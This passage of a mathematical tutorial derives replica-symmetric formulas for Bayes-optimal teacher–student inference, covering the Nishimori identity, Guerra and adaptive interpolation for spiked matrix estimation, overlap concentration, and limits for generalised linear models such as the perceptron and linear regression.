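for every bounded continuous function $g$.

The teacher produces the pair $(x^*,Y)$ by drawing $x^*$ from the prior and then $Y$ given $x^*$. By Bayes' rule, drawing $Y$ from its marginal law and then $x^*$ from the posterior given $Y$ gives the same joint law. So $x^*$ is itself a posterior draw, independent of the replicas given $Y$, and replacing one replica with $x^*$ doesn't change the joint law of $Y$ and the replicas. This proof requires the student's posterior to be correct, so it fails if the student has the wrong $\lambda$ or the wrong prior.

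The consequences are less obvious than the proof. In the earlier example of a single weight $w^*=\pm1$ observed as $y=sw^*+z$, the identity $\mathbb E[w^*\langle w\rangle]=\mathbb E[\langle w\rangle^2]$ becomes

$$\mathbb E\tanh(s^2+sz)=\mathbb E\tanh^2(s^2+sz).$$

At $s=1$ both sides are about 0.550. In the matrix problem, the identity gives $Q$ the same law as the overlap $R$ between two replicas, and

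$$\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbb E\big[\langle x_i\rangle^2\big],$$

which lies between 0 and $\rho$.

The function $g$ may depend on the data but not separately on the noise, because $Z=Y-\sqrt{\lambda/N}\,x^*x^{*\mathsf T}$ has the truth hidden inside it. A calculation must first remove the explicit noise by integration by parts and apply the identity afterwards. (Barbier and Macris (2017), in *The adaptive interpolation method*, call the name an abuse. Nishimori's own identity concerns models with an additional symmetry that eliminates the signal altogether, and the version here is plain Bayes' rule.)

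The two steps together give a rule for the effect of extra data, which does most of the work below. Suppose the student also sees $\sqrt s\,u(x^*)+z$ for some function $u$ and a fresh Gaussian $z$. With $u=u(x)$ and $u^*=u(x^*)$, the exponent gains the terms $\sqrt s\,zu+s\,uu^*-\frac s2u^2$, so

$$\frac{d}{ds}\mathbb E\ln Z=\mathbb E\Big\langle\frac{z\,u}{2\sqrt s}+u\,u^*-\frac{u^2}{2}\Big\rangle .$$

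Integration by parts turns $\mathbb E[z\langle u\rangle]$ into $\sqrt s\,\mathbb E[\langle u^2\rangle-\langle u\rangle^2]$. The terms in $\langle u^2\rangle$ cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{d}{ds}\mathbb E\ln Z=\mathbb E\big[u^*\langle u\rangle\big]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\langle u\rangle^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[u^*\langle u\rangle\big].$$

This is the identity of Guo, Shamai and Verdú, written for the free entropy. The middle expression also shows why the sign changes. The noise contributes $-\frac12\mathbb E[\langle u\rangle^2]$, as in a spin glass, and the signal contributes $\mathbb E[u^*\langle u\rangle]$, which by the Nishimori identity is twice as large and has the opposite sign.

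### A lower bound from a constant path

The solvable model at the far end of the path is a scalar Gaussian channel, in which the student sees a single number $\sqrt r\,x^*+z$. Its free entropy is

$$\psi(r)=\mathbb E\ln\int dP_0(x)\,\exp\Big(\sqrt r\,zx+r\,xx^*-\frac r2x^2\Big).$$

By the rule above, $\psi'(r)=\frac12\big(\rho-\mathrm{mmse}(r)\big)$, where $\mathrm{mmse}(r)$ is the smallest possible mean squared error in estimating $x^*$. More signal cannot increase that error, so $\psi$ is nondecreasing and convex. Miolane's notes give $\psi(r)=\frac12\big(r-\ln(1+r)\big)$ for a standard Gaussian prior and $\psi(r)=\mathbb E\ln\cosh(\sqrt r\,z+r)-\frac r2$ for a prior on $\pm1$.

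Now fix $q\ge0$ and let $t$ run from the original model at $t=0$ to the decoupled model at $t=1$, the reverse of Guerra's direction. At $t$ the student sees

$$Y_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{(1-t)\lambda}{N}}\;x^*_ix^*_j+Z_{ij}\quad(i<j),\qquad y_i=\sqrt{t\lambda q}\;x^*_i+z_i\quad(i\le N).$$

As $t$ increases from 0 to 1, the observation of the matrix weakens and a direct observation of each component strengthens. Each $t$ defines an inference problem with known parameters, so the Nishimori identity holds along the entire path. Let $\varphi(t)$ be the free entropy per component. Then $\varphi(0)=f_N$, and $\varphi(1)=\psi(\lambda q)$ because the components have decoupled.

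The derivative follows from the rule for extra data. For each pair, $u=x_ix_j$ and the strength falls at rate $\lambda/N$. For each component, $u=x_i$ and the strength grows at rate $\lambda q$. Hence

$$\varphi'(t)=-\frac{\lambda}{2N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb E\langle x_ix_jx^*_ix^*_j\rangle_t+\frac{\lambda q}{2N}\sum_i\mathbb E\langle x_ix^*_i\rangle_t .$$

The first sum is $\frac{N^2}{2}\mathbb E\langle Q^2\rangle_t$ apart from diagonal terms, which contribute $O(1/N)$ to $\varphi'$ (exactly $\frac{\lambda}{4N}$ for entries $\pm1$). Completing the square gives

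$$\varphi'(t)=\frac{\lambda q^2}{4}-\frac\lambda4\,\mathbb E\big\langle(Q-q)^2\big\rangle_t+O\Big(\frac1N\Big),$$

and integrating from 0 to 1 gives the sum rule

$$f_N=\psi(\lambda q)-\frac{\lambda q^2}{4}+\frac\lambda4\int_0^1\mathbb E\big\langle(Q-q)^2\big\rangle_t\,dt+O\Big(\frac1N\Big).$$

Guerra's sum rule for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model has the same remainder, with $\beta^2=\lambda$ and the overlap taken between two replicas, but with a minus sign. In *Estimation in the spiked Wigner model*, El Alaoui and Krzakala (2018) give the derivative before applying the Nishimori identity, with $t$ running towards the original model. It contains $-\frac\lambda4\mathbb E\langle(R-q)^2\rangle$ from the noise and $+\frac\lambda2\mathbb E\langle(Q-q)^2\rangle$ from the signal. By the Nishimori identity, $R$ and $Q$ have the same law, so these terms sum to $+\frac\lambda4\mathbb E\langle(R-q)^2\rangle$.

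Dropping the remainder now lowers the right-hand side, so

$$f_N\;\ge\;\psi(\lambda q)-\frac{\lambda q^2}{4}-\frac KN$$

for every $q\ge0$, with a constant $K$ that does not depend on $N$. The best bound comes from the largest value of the potential $F(q)=\psi(\lambda q)-\frac{\lambda q^2}{4}$, whereas a spin glass calls for the smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q=\rho-\mathrm{mmse}(\lambda q).$$

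This is a consistency condition. If the overlap is $q$, the student effectively observes each component directly with strength $\lambda q$, and an observation of that strength must produce the same overlap $q$.

The theorem in Lelarge and Miolane's *Fundamental limits of symmetric low-rank matrix estimation* (2016) covers every prior with a finite second moment. For a Gaussian prior of variance 1, they find that the maximiser is $q^*=\max(0,1-1/\lambda)$. At $\lambda=2$ the potential is 0.0160 at $q=0.25$, 0.0284 at $q=0.5$ and 0.0106 at $q=0.75$. All three values are lower bounds on the limit, and 0.0284 is the limit itself. The best mean squared error on the products $x^*_ix^*_j$ tends to $\rho^2-q^{*2}$, which is 0.75 at $\lambda=2$. For $\lambda\le1$ this limiting error is 1, the same as the student would get by ignoring the data and always answering zero. Lelarge and Miolane also show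 that, for this prior, suitably scaled principal component analysis reaches the optimal error.

### Letting the path follow the overlap

A matching upper bound requires the remainder to vanish, but nobody knows the overlap of the interpolating model in advance. Barbier and Macris avoid the problem by choosing the path after the overlap.

This choice has a heuristic explanation. In a large system, the entries of $Y$ in row $i$ act roughly like one direct observation of $x^*_i$ with strength $(1-t)\lambda q$, where $q$ is the current overlap, because the student has only estimates of the other components. Increasing $t$ by $dt$ removes $\lambda q\,dt$ of this strength. The adaptive path compensates at the current rate, which keeps the total strength for each component the same, whereas a constant path compensates at a rate fixed beforehand.

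To carry this out, replace the direct observation by $y_i=\sqrt{r(t)}\,x^*_i+z_i$ with

$$r(t)=\varepsilon+\lambda\int_0^tq(s)\,ds .$$

The function $q(t)\ge0$ is still free, and $\varepsilon>0$ is a small extra strength, present from the start. Nothing changes in the calculation of the derivative except that $q$ becomes $q(t)$. Let $f_{N,\varepsilon}$ be the free entropy of the original model with the extra observation. The sum rule becomes

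$$f_{N,\varepsilon}=\psi\Big(\varepsilon+\lambda\int_0^1q(t)\,dt\Big)-\frac\lambda4\int_0^1q(t)^2dt+\frac\lambda4\int_0^1\mathbb E\big\langle(Q-q(t))^2\big\rangle_t\,dt+O\Big(\frac1N\Big).$$

We would like to set $q(t)=\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle_t$, the mean overlap at $t$. The definition looks circular, because the overlap at $t$ depends on the path. But it depends on the path only through the current strength $r(t)$, so it equals $G_N(t,r(t))$ for a fixed function $G_N$. The requirement is then an ordinary differential equation,

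$$r'(t)=\lambda\,G_N\big(t,r(t)\big),\qquad r(0)=\varepsilon .$$

For finite $N$ the function $G_N$ is smooth and lies between 0 and $\rho$, so the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem guarantees exactly one solution on $[0,1]$. The proof needs only the existence of this solution, not its explicit form. The path is also deterministic, since $G_N$ averages over all datasets, so we can give the student $r(t)$ and the model stays Bayes-optimal at every $t$.

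With this choice, the remainder is $\frac\lambda4V_\varepsilon$, where

$$V_\varepsilon=\int_0^1\mathbb E\big\langle(Q-\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle_t)^2\big\rangle_t\,dt$$

is the variance of the overlap, averaged along the path. Let $\bar q=\int_0^1q(t)\,dt$. Jensen's inequality gives $\int_0^1q(t)^2dt\ge\bar q^2$. By the rule for extra data, strengthening the direct observation by $\varepsilon$ raises a free entropy by at least 0 and at most $\varepsilon\rho/2$. Together these give

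$$f_N\;\le\;f_{N,\varepsilon}\;\le\;\sup_{q\ge0}\Big[\psi(\lambda q)-\frac{\lambda q^2}{4}\Big]+\frac{\varepsilon\rho}{2}+\frac\lambda4V_\varepsilon+O\Big(\frac1N\Big).$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $V_\varepsilon$ can go to zero together, the upper bound meets the lower one, and

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}f_N=\sup_{q\ge0}\Big[\psi(\lambda q)-\frac{\lambda q^2}{4}\Big].$$

Barbier and Macris prove this for every $\lambda>0$ and every prior with bounded support. They assume bounded support for convenience in the concentration estimates and expect four finite moments to be enough.

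The adapted path turns out to be nearly flat. The sum rule gives $f_N\approx F(\bar q)-\frac\lambda4\int_0^1(q(t)-\bar q)^2dt$, and since the limit is the maximum of $F$, the last integral must vanish as $N$ grows. The constant path at $q^*$ would therefore have worked too, but proving that directly would require knowing the overlap along it. (The equation for $r$ is also the characteristic equation of a Hamilton–Jacobi equation for the free entropy, which some later work takes as its starting point.)

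The first version of the method, in Barbier and Macris's 2017 paper, divides the path into $K$ steps instead of using a differential equation. Step $k$ replaces a share $1/K$ of the matrix signal with a direct observation that has its own parameter $q_k$, which they set to the mean overlap at the start of the step. That overlap depends only on $q_1,\dots,q_{k-1}$, so they can choose the parameters one after another. The overlap changes by at most order $N/K$ within a step, and $K=N^2$ steps are enough. This is Euler's scheme for the differential equation above. The continuous form appears in *The adaptive interpolation method for proving replica formulas* (2019). This tutorial begins with the Curie–Weiss model, a magnet without randomness in which every pair of spins attracts equally, and the magnetisation replaces the overlap.

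### The role of the small extra observation

The strength $\varepsilon$ may look like a technicality, but the argument fails without it. Suppose the prior is symmetric, as for entries $\pm1$. The matrix $x^*x^{*\mathsf T}$ is the same for $x^*$ and $-x^*$, so without a direct observation the posterior gives $x$ and $-x$ equal weight, and the mean overlap is zero. At $\varepsilon=0$ the differential equation then has the solution $r(t)=0$ for all $t$. The path never leaves zero, and the sum rule reduces to

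$$f_N=\frac\lambda4\int_0^1\mathbb E\langle Q^2\rangle_t\,dt+O\Big(\frac1N\Big),$$

which is true but useless, because the overlap takes the values $+q^*$ and $-q^*$ with equal probability and has variance near $q^{*2}$. A small direct observation breaks the tie between $x$ and $-x$.

The direct observation also helps when there is no symmetry to break. At certain values of $\lambda$ the potential can have two maximisers of equal height, and the overlap may then jump between them from one dataset to another. Changing the strength of the observation slightly makes one higher than the other. The bad strengths are not known in advance, so the proof averages over $\varepsilon$ in a short interval $[s_N,2s_N]$ with $s_N\to0$. Since the upper bound on $f_N$ holds for each $\varepsilon$ separately, one good value in the interval is enough, and a small average of $V_\varepsilon$ guarantees that one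 exists.

### Why the overlap concentrates

Let $g_N(t,r)$ be the free entropy per component when the matrix has strength $(1-t)\lambda$ and the direct observation has strength $r$. Its slope in $r$ is half the mean overlap, $\partial_rg_N=\frac12G_N$. For a single dataset, however, the derivative of $\frac1N\ln Z$ in $r$ is not an overlap but the posterior average of

$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_i\Big(x_ix^*_i+\frac{z_ix_i}{2\sqrt r}-\frac{x_i^2}{2}\Big).$$

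The proof controls $\mathcal L$ first and then returns to $Q$. Integration by parts and the Nishimori identity give the exact relation

$$\mathbb E\big\langle(\mathcal L-\mathbb E\langle\mathcal L\rangle)^2\big\rangle=\frac14\Big(\mathbb E\langle Q^2\rangle-(\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle)^2\Big)+\frac12\Big(\mathbb E\langle Q^2\rangle-\mathbb E[\langle Q\rangle^2]\Big)+\frac{\rho}{4Nr}.$$

No term on the right is negative, so the variance of $Q$ is at most four times the variance of $\mathcal L$.

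The variance of $\mathcal L$ has two sources:

$$\mathbb E\big\langle(\mathcal L-\mathbb E\langle\mathcal L\rangle)^2\big\rangle=\mathbb E\big\langle(\mathcal L-\langle\mathcal L\rangle)^2\big\rangle+\mathbb E\big[(\langle\mathcal L\rangle-\mathbb E\langle\mathcal L\rangle)^2\big].$$

The first term measures how much $\mathcal L$ varies between posterior draws for the same data, and the second measures how much its posterior average varies between datasets.

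**Fluctuations within the posterior.** Differentiating the free entropy twice in $r$ produces a posterior variance, and the result is

$$\mathbb E\big\langle(\mathcal L-\langle\mathcal L\rangle)^2\big\rangle\le\frac1N\,\partial_r^2g_N+\frac{\rho}{4Nr}.$$

The curvature $\partial_r^2g_N$ can be very large near a kink in the limiting free entropy, where the slope increases by a finite amount over an interval of $r$ that shrinks as $N$ grows. But the slope lies between 0 and $\rho/2$, so the integral of the curvature over any range of $r$ is at most $\rho/2$. The integral of the posterior fluctuations over $r$ from $s_N$ to $2s_N$ is at most $\frac\rho N\big(\frac12+\frac14\ln2\big)$.

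The argument for fluctuations between datasets starts from the concentration of the free entropy, $\frac1N\ln Z$. Barbier and Macris prove that it differs from its mean by more than $u$ with probability at most about $e^{-cNu^2}$, where $c$ depends on $\lambda$ and $M$. For the Gaussian noise, they interpolate between two independent copies of the noise, a method that goes back to Guerra and Toninelli. For the signal, they use McDiarmid's inequality, which applies because changing one entry of $x^*$ changes $\ln Z$ by a bounded amount, and hence $\frac1N\ln Z$ by $O(1/N)$.

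This controls the value of a function, but $\langle\mathcal L\rangle$ is its derivative. Convexity bridges the gap, since two convex functions that are close together must have similar slopes wherever the slope is not changing quickly. The free entropy of one dataset is convex in $r$ after a small correction (subtracting $\frac{M\sqrt r}{N}\sum_i|z_i|$, which itself hardly fluctuates). Let $\Phi(r)$ be the corrected function and $\phi(r)$ its mean. For any $\delta>0$,

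$$|\Phi'(r)-\phi'(r)|\le\frac1\delta\sum_{v\in\{r-\delta,\,r,\,r+\delta\}}|\Phi(v)-\phi(v)|+\phi'(r+\delta)-\phi'(r-\delta).$$

The sum is small by concentration if $\delta$ does not shrink too quickly. The last difference may be large near a kink, but its integral over $r$ is at most a constant times $\delta$ as long as the slope is bounded. Averaging over the strength again removes the bad points. Choosing $\delta$ to balance the two contributions, Barbier and Macris obtain

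$$\int_{s_N}^{2s_N}V_\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{C}{s_N^2N^a}$$

for any exponent $a<\frac14$. (They state it for the discrete path, uniformly in the number of steps.)

Dividing by the length $s_N$ of the interval shows that the average of $V_\varepsilon$ tends to zero when $s_N^3N^a\to\infty$. The choice $s_N=N^{-0.07}$ satisfies this condition, but it is still 0.38 when $N$ is a million. The estimate is meant to prove a limit and gives little information about the error at realistic sizes.

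### From the strength ε to the strength r

Both estimates control an integral over $r$, the strength of the direct observation at a given $t$. The proof averages over $\varepsilon$, the strength at $t=0$, so it still has to relate $\varepsilon$ to $r$. The differential equation maps each starting value $\varepsilon$ to its own value $r_\varepsilon(t)$. If this map compressed the interval $[s_N,2s_N]$ into a tiny neighbourhood of a bad $r$, every starting value would lead to a bad point, and averaging over $\varepsilon$ would not help.

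The change of variables involves the Jacobian $J=\partial r_\varepsilon(t)/\partial\varepsilon$. For a nonnegative function $h$, such as the curvature of the free entropy,

$$\int_{s_N}^{2s_N}h\big(r_\varepsilon(t)\big)\,d\varepsilon=\int_{r_{s_N}(t)}^{r_{2s_N}(t)}\frac{h(r)}{J}\,dr\;\le\;\int_{r_{s_N}(t)}^{r_{2s_N}(t)}h(r)\,dr\qquad\text{if }J\ge1 .$$

Differentiating the equation for $r$ with respect to its starting value gives $\partial_tJ=\lambda\,(\partial_rG_N)\,J$ with $J=1$ at $t=0$. The solution, known as Liouville's formula, is

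$$J=\exp\Big(\lambda\int_0^t\partial_rG_N\big(s,r_\varepsilon(s)\big)\,ds\Big).$$

The condition $J\ge1$ therefore holds if the mean overlap never decreases when the direct observation gets stronger. This is what one expects of extra information, and the Nishimori identity makes it exact:

$$\partial_rG_N=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\Big[\big(\langle x_ix_j\rangle-\langle x_i\rangle\langle x_j\rangle\big)^2\Big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

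Solutions that start apart can only move further apart, so an average over starting values is at least as spread out as an average over $r$. With several hidden units, the overlap and the strength become matrices, and the corresponding condition is on a determinant.

Spin glasses have no counterpart to this argument. The relation between $\mathcal L$ and $Q$ and the formula for $\partial_rG_N$ both come from the Nishimori identity. Concentration holds generally in Bayes-optimal inference. *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference* (Barbier, 2019) extends it to matrix overlaps, and *Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference* (2020) extends it to overlaps among any number of replicas, again after small perturbations.

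### Other proofs of the same limit

The formula for rank-one estimation had already been proved when the adaptive method appeared. All the proofs get the lower bound from Guerra's interpolation but differ in how they obtain the upper bound. *Mutual information for symmetric rank-one matrix estimation* (2016) analyses a message-passing algorithm whose overlap with the signal $x^*$ can be computed. The posterior mean must do at least as well as the algorithm, which completes the proof whenever the algorithm reaches $q^*$. When the algorithm stalls at a smaller overlap, the proof replaces the model with a chain of coupled copies that has the same mutual information but on which the algorithm does not stall. Lelarge and Miolane instead compare the systems with $N$ and $N+1$ variables, and they make the overlap concentrate by revealing a small fraction of the entries of $x^*$.

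El Alaoui and Krzakala later gave a proof, a few pages long, that uses only constant paths. They restrict the posterior to vectors whose overlap with $x^*$ lies in a narrow window around a value $m$. This makes the signal's contribution to the remainder, $\frac\lambda2\mathbb E\langle(Q-m)^2\rangle$, negligible. The noise's contribution remains and has Guerra's original sign, so it gives an upper bound. Maximising over $m$ recovers the formula with an error of order $\ln N/\sqrt N$.

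This shortcut depends on the discarded term having a definite sign. El Alaoui and Krzakala's proof therefore extends to tensors (arrays with more than two indices) only when the number of indices is even. The adaptive path makes the remainder vanish, so its sign doesn't matter and the method also works for odd numbers of indices.

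## What is the limit for a one-layer network, and what does it predict?

A one-layer network has a single vector $w^*$ of $d$ weights, drawn independently from the prior $P_0$, and each label depends on its input through one number:

$$Y_\mu=\varphi\Big(\frac{w^*\cdot X_\mu}{\sqrt d},A_\mu\Big)+\sqrt\Delta\,Z_\mu .$$

Here $\varphi$ is the activation, $A_\mu$ is any randomness inside it, such as a random label flip, and $Z_\mu$ is standard Gaussian noise, which is absent when $\Delta=0$. This is the generalised linear model. It becomes linear regression when $\varphi(z)=z$, the perceptron when $\varphi(z)=\mathrm{sign}(z)$, and a real-valued version of phase retrieval when $\varphi(z)=|z|$. Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that record only magnitudes.

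Physicists had derived the free entropy of the perceptron with the replica method by 1990, and a formula for general activations followed. Until 2017, the only proof was for linear regression with Gaussian noise. That year, Barbier and colleagues proved the general formula by adaptive interpolation.

### Two scalar problems

With $\alpha=n/d$ fixed and $\rho$ the mean square of a weight, the theorem states that

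$$\lim_{d\to\infty}f_d=\sup_{0\le q\le\rho}\;\inf_{r\ge0}\;\Big[\psi(r)+\alpha\Psi(q)-\frac{rq}{2}\Big].$$

The bracket is the replica-symmetric potential. Its first term is the function $\psi$ from rank-one matrix estimation, which is the free entropy for estimating a single weight $w_1^*$ from the observation $\sqrt r\,w_1^*+z$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise. This term depends on the prior but not on the activation.

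The second term depends on the activation and, apart from $\rho$, not on the prior. It describes a student who must interpret a single label. Let $V$ and $W^*$ be independent standard Gaussian numbers. The student knows $V$ but not $W^*$, and sees a label $\tilde Y$ drawn from $P_{\rm out}(\cdot\mid\sqrt q\,V+\sqrt{\rho-q}\,W^*)$. Then

$$\Psi(q)=\mathbb E\ln\int\frac{dw\,e^{-w^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;P_{\rm out}\big(\tilde Y\,\big|\,\sqrt q\,V+\sqrt{\rho-q}\,w\big).$$

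The term $\sqrt q\,V$ represents the part of a new input's pre-activation that a student with overlap $q$ can compute, and $\sqrt{\rho-q}\,W^*$ represents the rest. So $\Psi(q)$ is the average log-probability that this student assigns to the next label. It never decreases with $q$, because more information about the weights improves prediction.

The remaining part, $\inf_r[\psi(r)-rq/2]$, works in the opposite direction. It never increases with $q$, and it is zero at $q=0$. The supremum over $q$ balances the two. At the optimum both derivatives vanish, which gives

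$$q=2\psi'(r),\qquad r=2\alpha\Psi'(q).$$

The first equation gives the overlap $q$ that results from observing each weight directly with strength $r$. The second gives the strength $r$ at which a direct observation would give the student as much information about each weight as all the labels together do when the overlap is $q$. When the equations have several solutions, the limit is the largest value the potential takes at those solutions.

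Let $q^*$ be the optimal $q$. The optimal $q$ and $r$ change with $\alpha$, but their change has no first-order effect on the potential, so the slope of the limit in $\alpha$ is $\Psi(q^*)$. This agrees with the earlier observation that the slope is minus the best logarithmic loss on a new label.

### When the theorem holds

The proof starts with Gaussian inputs, a bounded prior and a smooth bounded activation, and then removes most of these restrictions by approximation. The version that Barbier and colleagues published in 2019 requires the following:

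- The prior has a finite third moment and at least two possible values.
- The outputs $\varphi(w^*\cdot X_\mu/\sqrt d,A_\mu)$ have a bounded moment of some order above two.
- The entries of the inputs are independent, with mean zero, variance one and bounded third moments. They need not be Gaussian.
- For almost every value of $A_\mu$, the activation is continuous except on a set of measure zero, which allows jumps such as that of the sign function.
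- Either $\Delta>0$, however small, or $\Delta=0$ and the labels are discrete.

The last condition is needed because the density that defines $Z$ generally degenerates when labels are continuous and noiseless. The student must also be Bayes-optimal, because the proof uses the Nishimori identity throughout.

### From the optimal q to the errors

The optimal $q^*$ is unique for all but countably many values of $\alpha$, provided the label depends on the pre-activation. When $q^*$ is unique and all moments of the prior are finite, the absolute value of the overlap between a posterior draw and the true weights converges in probability to $q^*$. The best mean squared error on a weight tends to $\rho-q^*$.

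The absolute value matters for activations such as $|z|$, because $w^*$ and $-w^*$ produce the same labels. With a symmetric prior, the error on the weights then stays at $\rho$ for any amount of data. The error on the products $w_i^*w_j^*$ still tends to $\rho^2-q^{*2}$, as in rank-one matrix estimation.

To predict the output for a new input, the student averages over the unknown part of the pre-activation. The best squared error on the noise-free output tends to

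$$\mathbb E\big[\varphi(\sqrt\rho\,V,A)^2\big]-\mathbb E_V\Big[\big(\mathbb E_{w,A}\,\varphi(\sqrt{q^*}\,V+\sqrt{\rho-q^*}\,w,A)\big)^2\Big],$$

and predicting the noisy label costs an additional $\Delta$.

For labels of plus or minus one, the fraction of wrong predictions is the more natural measure. For the perceptron, the best prediction is the sign of $V$, and the true label is the sign of $\sqrt{q^*}V+\sqrt{\rho-q^*}W^*$. The sum and $V$ are Gaussian with correlation $\sqrt{q^*/\rho}$, so their signs differ with probability $\frac1\pi\arccos\sqrt{q^*/\rho}$. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses this formula for Gaussian weights with $\rho=1$. In that case, an overlap of $q^*=1/2$ gives an error of 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

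### Linear regression by hand

Take standard Gaussian weights, as many samples as weights ($\alpha=1$) and noise variance $\Delta=\frac12$. Given $V$, the label is Gaussian with variance $\Delta+1-q$, and $\Psi$ is minus its entropy:

$$\psi(r)=\tfrac12\big(r-\ln(1+r)\big),\qquad \Psi(q)=-\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e(\tfrac32-q)\big).$$

(*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* uses the same $\Psi$, with a different overlap inside it, for wide networks.) The two equations become

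$$q=\frac{r}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{1}{\frac32-q}.$$

Eliminating $r$ gives $q^2-\frac52q+1=0$, whose roots are $\frac12$ and 2. Only $q^*=\frac12$ is admissible, and it gives $r^*=1$. The student can therefore halve the error on the weights, from 1 to $\frac12$. The test error is $\frac12$ when measured against the noise-free output and 1 when measured against the noisy label.

The free entropy is $\psi(1)+\Psi(\frac12)-\frac14\approx-1.516$. Subtracting it from $\alpha\Psi(\rho)$, the limit of the one-sample term in the mutual information, leaves

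$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1dI(w^*;Y\mid X)=\tfrac12\ln2+\tfrac12\ln2-\tfrac14=\ln2-\tfrac14\approx0.443 .$$

The first $\frac12\ln2$ is the information in a direct observation of one weight at strength $r^*=1$, and the second is the information in one label about $W^*$ in the other scalar problem. Adding them counts some information twice. The $\frac14$, which is $r^*(\rho-q^*)/2$ in general, corrects for this.

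In this example we can check the result without the theorem. Given the inputs, the weights and labels are jointly Gaussian, so

$$I(w^*;Y\mid X)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\ln\det\Big(I+\frac{1}{d\Delta}\sum_\mu X_\mu X_\mu^{\mathsf T}\Big).$$

The Marchenko–Pastur theorem describes how the eigenvalues of $\frac1d\sum_\mu X_\mu X_\mu^{\mathsf T}$ spread out as $d$ grows. *Bounds for the Sum Capacity of Binary CDMA Systems* (2010) states it for both real and complex entries. For $\alpha=1$ the limiting density is $\frac1{2\pi}\sqrt{(4-\lambda)/\lambda}$ on the interval from 0 to 4. It diverges at zero, but Akrout and Heath (2026), in *A Finite-SNR Closed Form for the Full-CSI Capacity*, remove the singularity with the substitution $\lambda=4\sin^2\theta$, which turns the density into $\frac4\pi\cos^2\theta$ for $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The information per weight is then

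$$\tfrac12\int_0^4\ln(1+2\lambda)\,\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{4-\lambda}{\lambda}}\,d\lambda=\frac2\pi\int_0^{\pi/2}\cos^2\theta\,\ln(5-4\cos2\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Since $5-4\cos2\theta=|2-e^{2i\theta}|^2$, the logarithm has the Fourier series $2\ln2-2\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{\cos2k\theta}{k2^k}$. Only the constant and the $k=1$ term contribute to the integral against $\cos^2\theta=\frac12(1+\cos2\theta)$, and they give $\ln2$ and $-\frac14$, as the theorem predicts.

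The determinant formula needs Gaussian weights. If the weights are $+1$ or $-1$ and the noise stays Gaussian, the theorem gives an expression that Toshiyuki Tanaka had derived using statistical mechanics for many users sharing a radio channel. *Bounds for the Sum Capacity of Binary CDMA Systems* quotes it as an upper bound on the information.

### The perceptron's jump to perfect learning

A perceptron with weights $+1$ or $-1$ has $2^d$ possible weight vectors. Without noise, $Z$ is the fraction of them that survive all the labels, so $\ln2+f_d$ measures the logarithm of the number of survivors, per weight. Its limit is

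$$\ln2+\sup_q\inf_r\Big\{\mathbb E\ln\cosh(\sqrt r\,z+r)-\frac{r(1+q)}{2}+2\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[N(x)\ln N(x)\big]\Big\},$$

where $x=V\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ and $N$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

The supremum is attained at one of two solutions. At $q=1$ the expression is zero, so the number of weight vectors that fit the data is not exponentially large. The other solution has $q<1$, and its value starts at $\ln2$ when there are no data and decreases as the number of labels grows. As long as this value is positive, exponentially many weight vectors fit the data, and a typical one differs from the teacher in a finite fraction of its weights. When the value reaches zero, the supremum moves to $q=1$ and the overlap jumps to 1.

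Barbier and colleagues put the jump at $\alpha\approx1.249$, using careful numerics without rigorous error bounds. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) quotes 1.245, and evaluating the formula supports the lower figure. At $\alpha=1.249$ the competing solution has $q\approx0.696$ and $r\approx1.578$, and its value is already slightly negative, about $-0.0017$. The optimal test error drops from about 19% to zero at the jump. (In the limit $q^*=1$ means that the fraction of wrong weights vanishes, which is weaker than recovering every single one.)

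The threshold cannot be below one, because singling out one of $2^d$ vectors takes $d\ln2$ nats and each label provides at most $\ln2$. It is above one because the labels become partly predictable and so provide less information. Just before the jump, a new label provides about 0.39 nats.

With Gaussian weights, the student keeps improving as $\alpha$ grows but never becomes perfect. For sign labels and $q$ close to 1, the second equation is approximately $r=0.72\,\alpha/\sqrt{1-q}$, so $r$ diverges as the student approaches the teacher. With weights $\pm1$, the remaining error $1-q$ shrinks exponentially in $r$, which makes perfect learning a self-consistent solution at every $\alpha>0$. With Gaussian weights, $1-q$ shrinks only like $1/r$. Combining this with the equation for $r$ gives $\sqrt{1-q}\approx1/(0.72\,\alpha)$ for large $\alpha$, so the test error is about $0.44/\alpha$. Barbier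 and colleagues also find that the error decreases smoothly for weights that are mostly zero and otherwise Gaussian.

### An algorithm that follows the same equations

The theorem describes the best possible student, which may need exponential time. Generalised approximate message passing (GAMP) is a fast algorithm whose accuracy can be predicted from the same potential. GAMP keeps an estimate $\hat w_i$ of each weight and an average uncertainty $v$, and each round has four steps.

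1. Predict every pre-activation as $\omega_\mu=X_\mu\cdot\hat w/\sqrt d-v\,g_\mu$, where $g_\mu$ comes from the previous round and starts at zero. The subtraction removes the influence that label $\mu$ itself has had on $\hat w$.
2. Treat the true pre-activation as Gaussian with mean $\omega_\mu$ and variance $v$, compute its posterior mean given the label, and let the new $g_\mu$ be the shift in the mean divided by $v$.
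3. Set $\lambda$ to $\alpha$ times the average of $g_\mu^2$, and form $R_i=\hat w_i+\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt d}\sum_\mu X_{\mu i}\,g_\mu$. For large $d$, this acts like the true weight plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/\lambda$.
4. Replace $\hat w_i$ by the posterior mean of a weight given $R_i$, and update $v$.

(The pseudocode of Barbier and colleagues omits a factor $1/\sqrt v$ in the second step.)

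State evolution is the rule that tracks the overlap $q^t$ between the estimate and the true weights in large systems:

$$r^t=2\alpha\Psi'(q^t),\qquad q^{t+1}=2\psi'(r^t).$$

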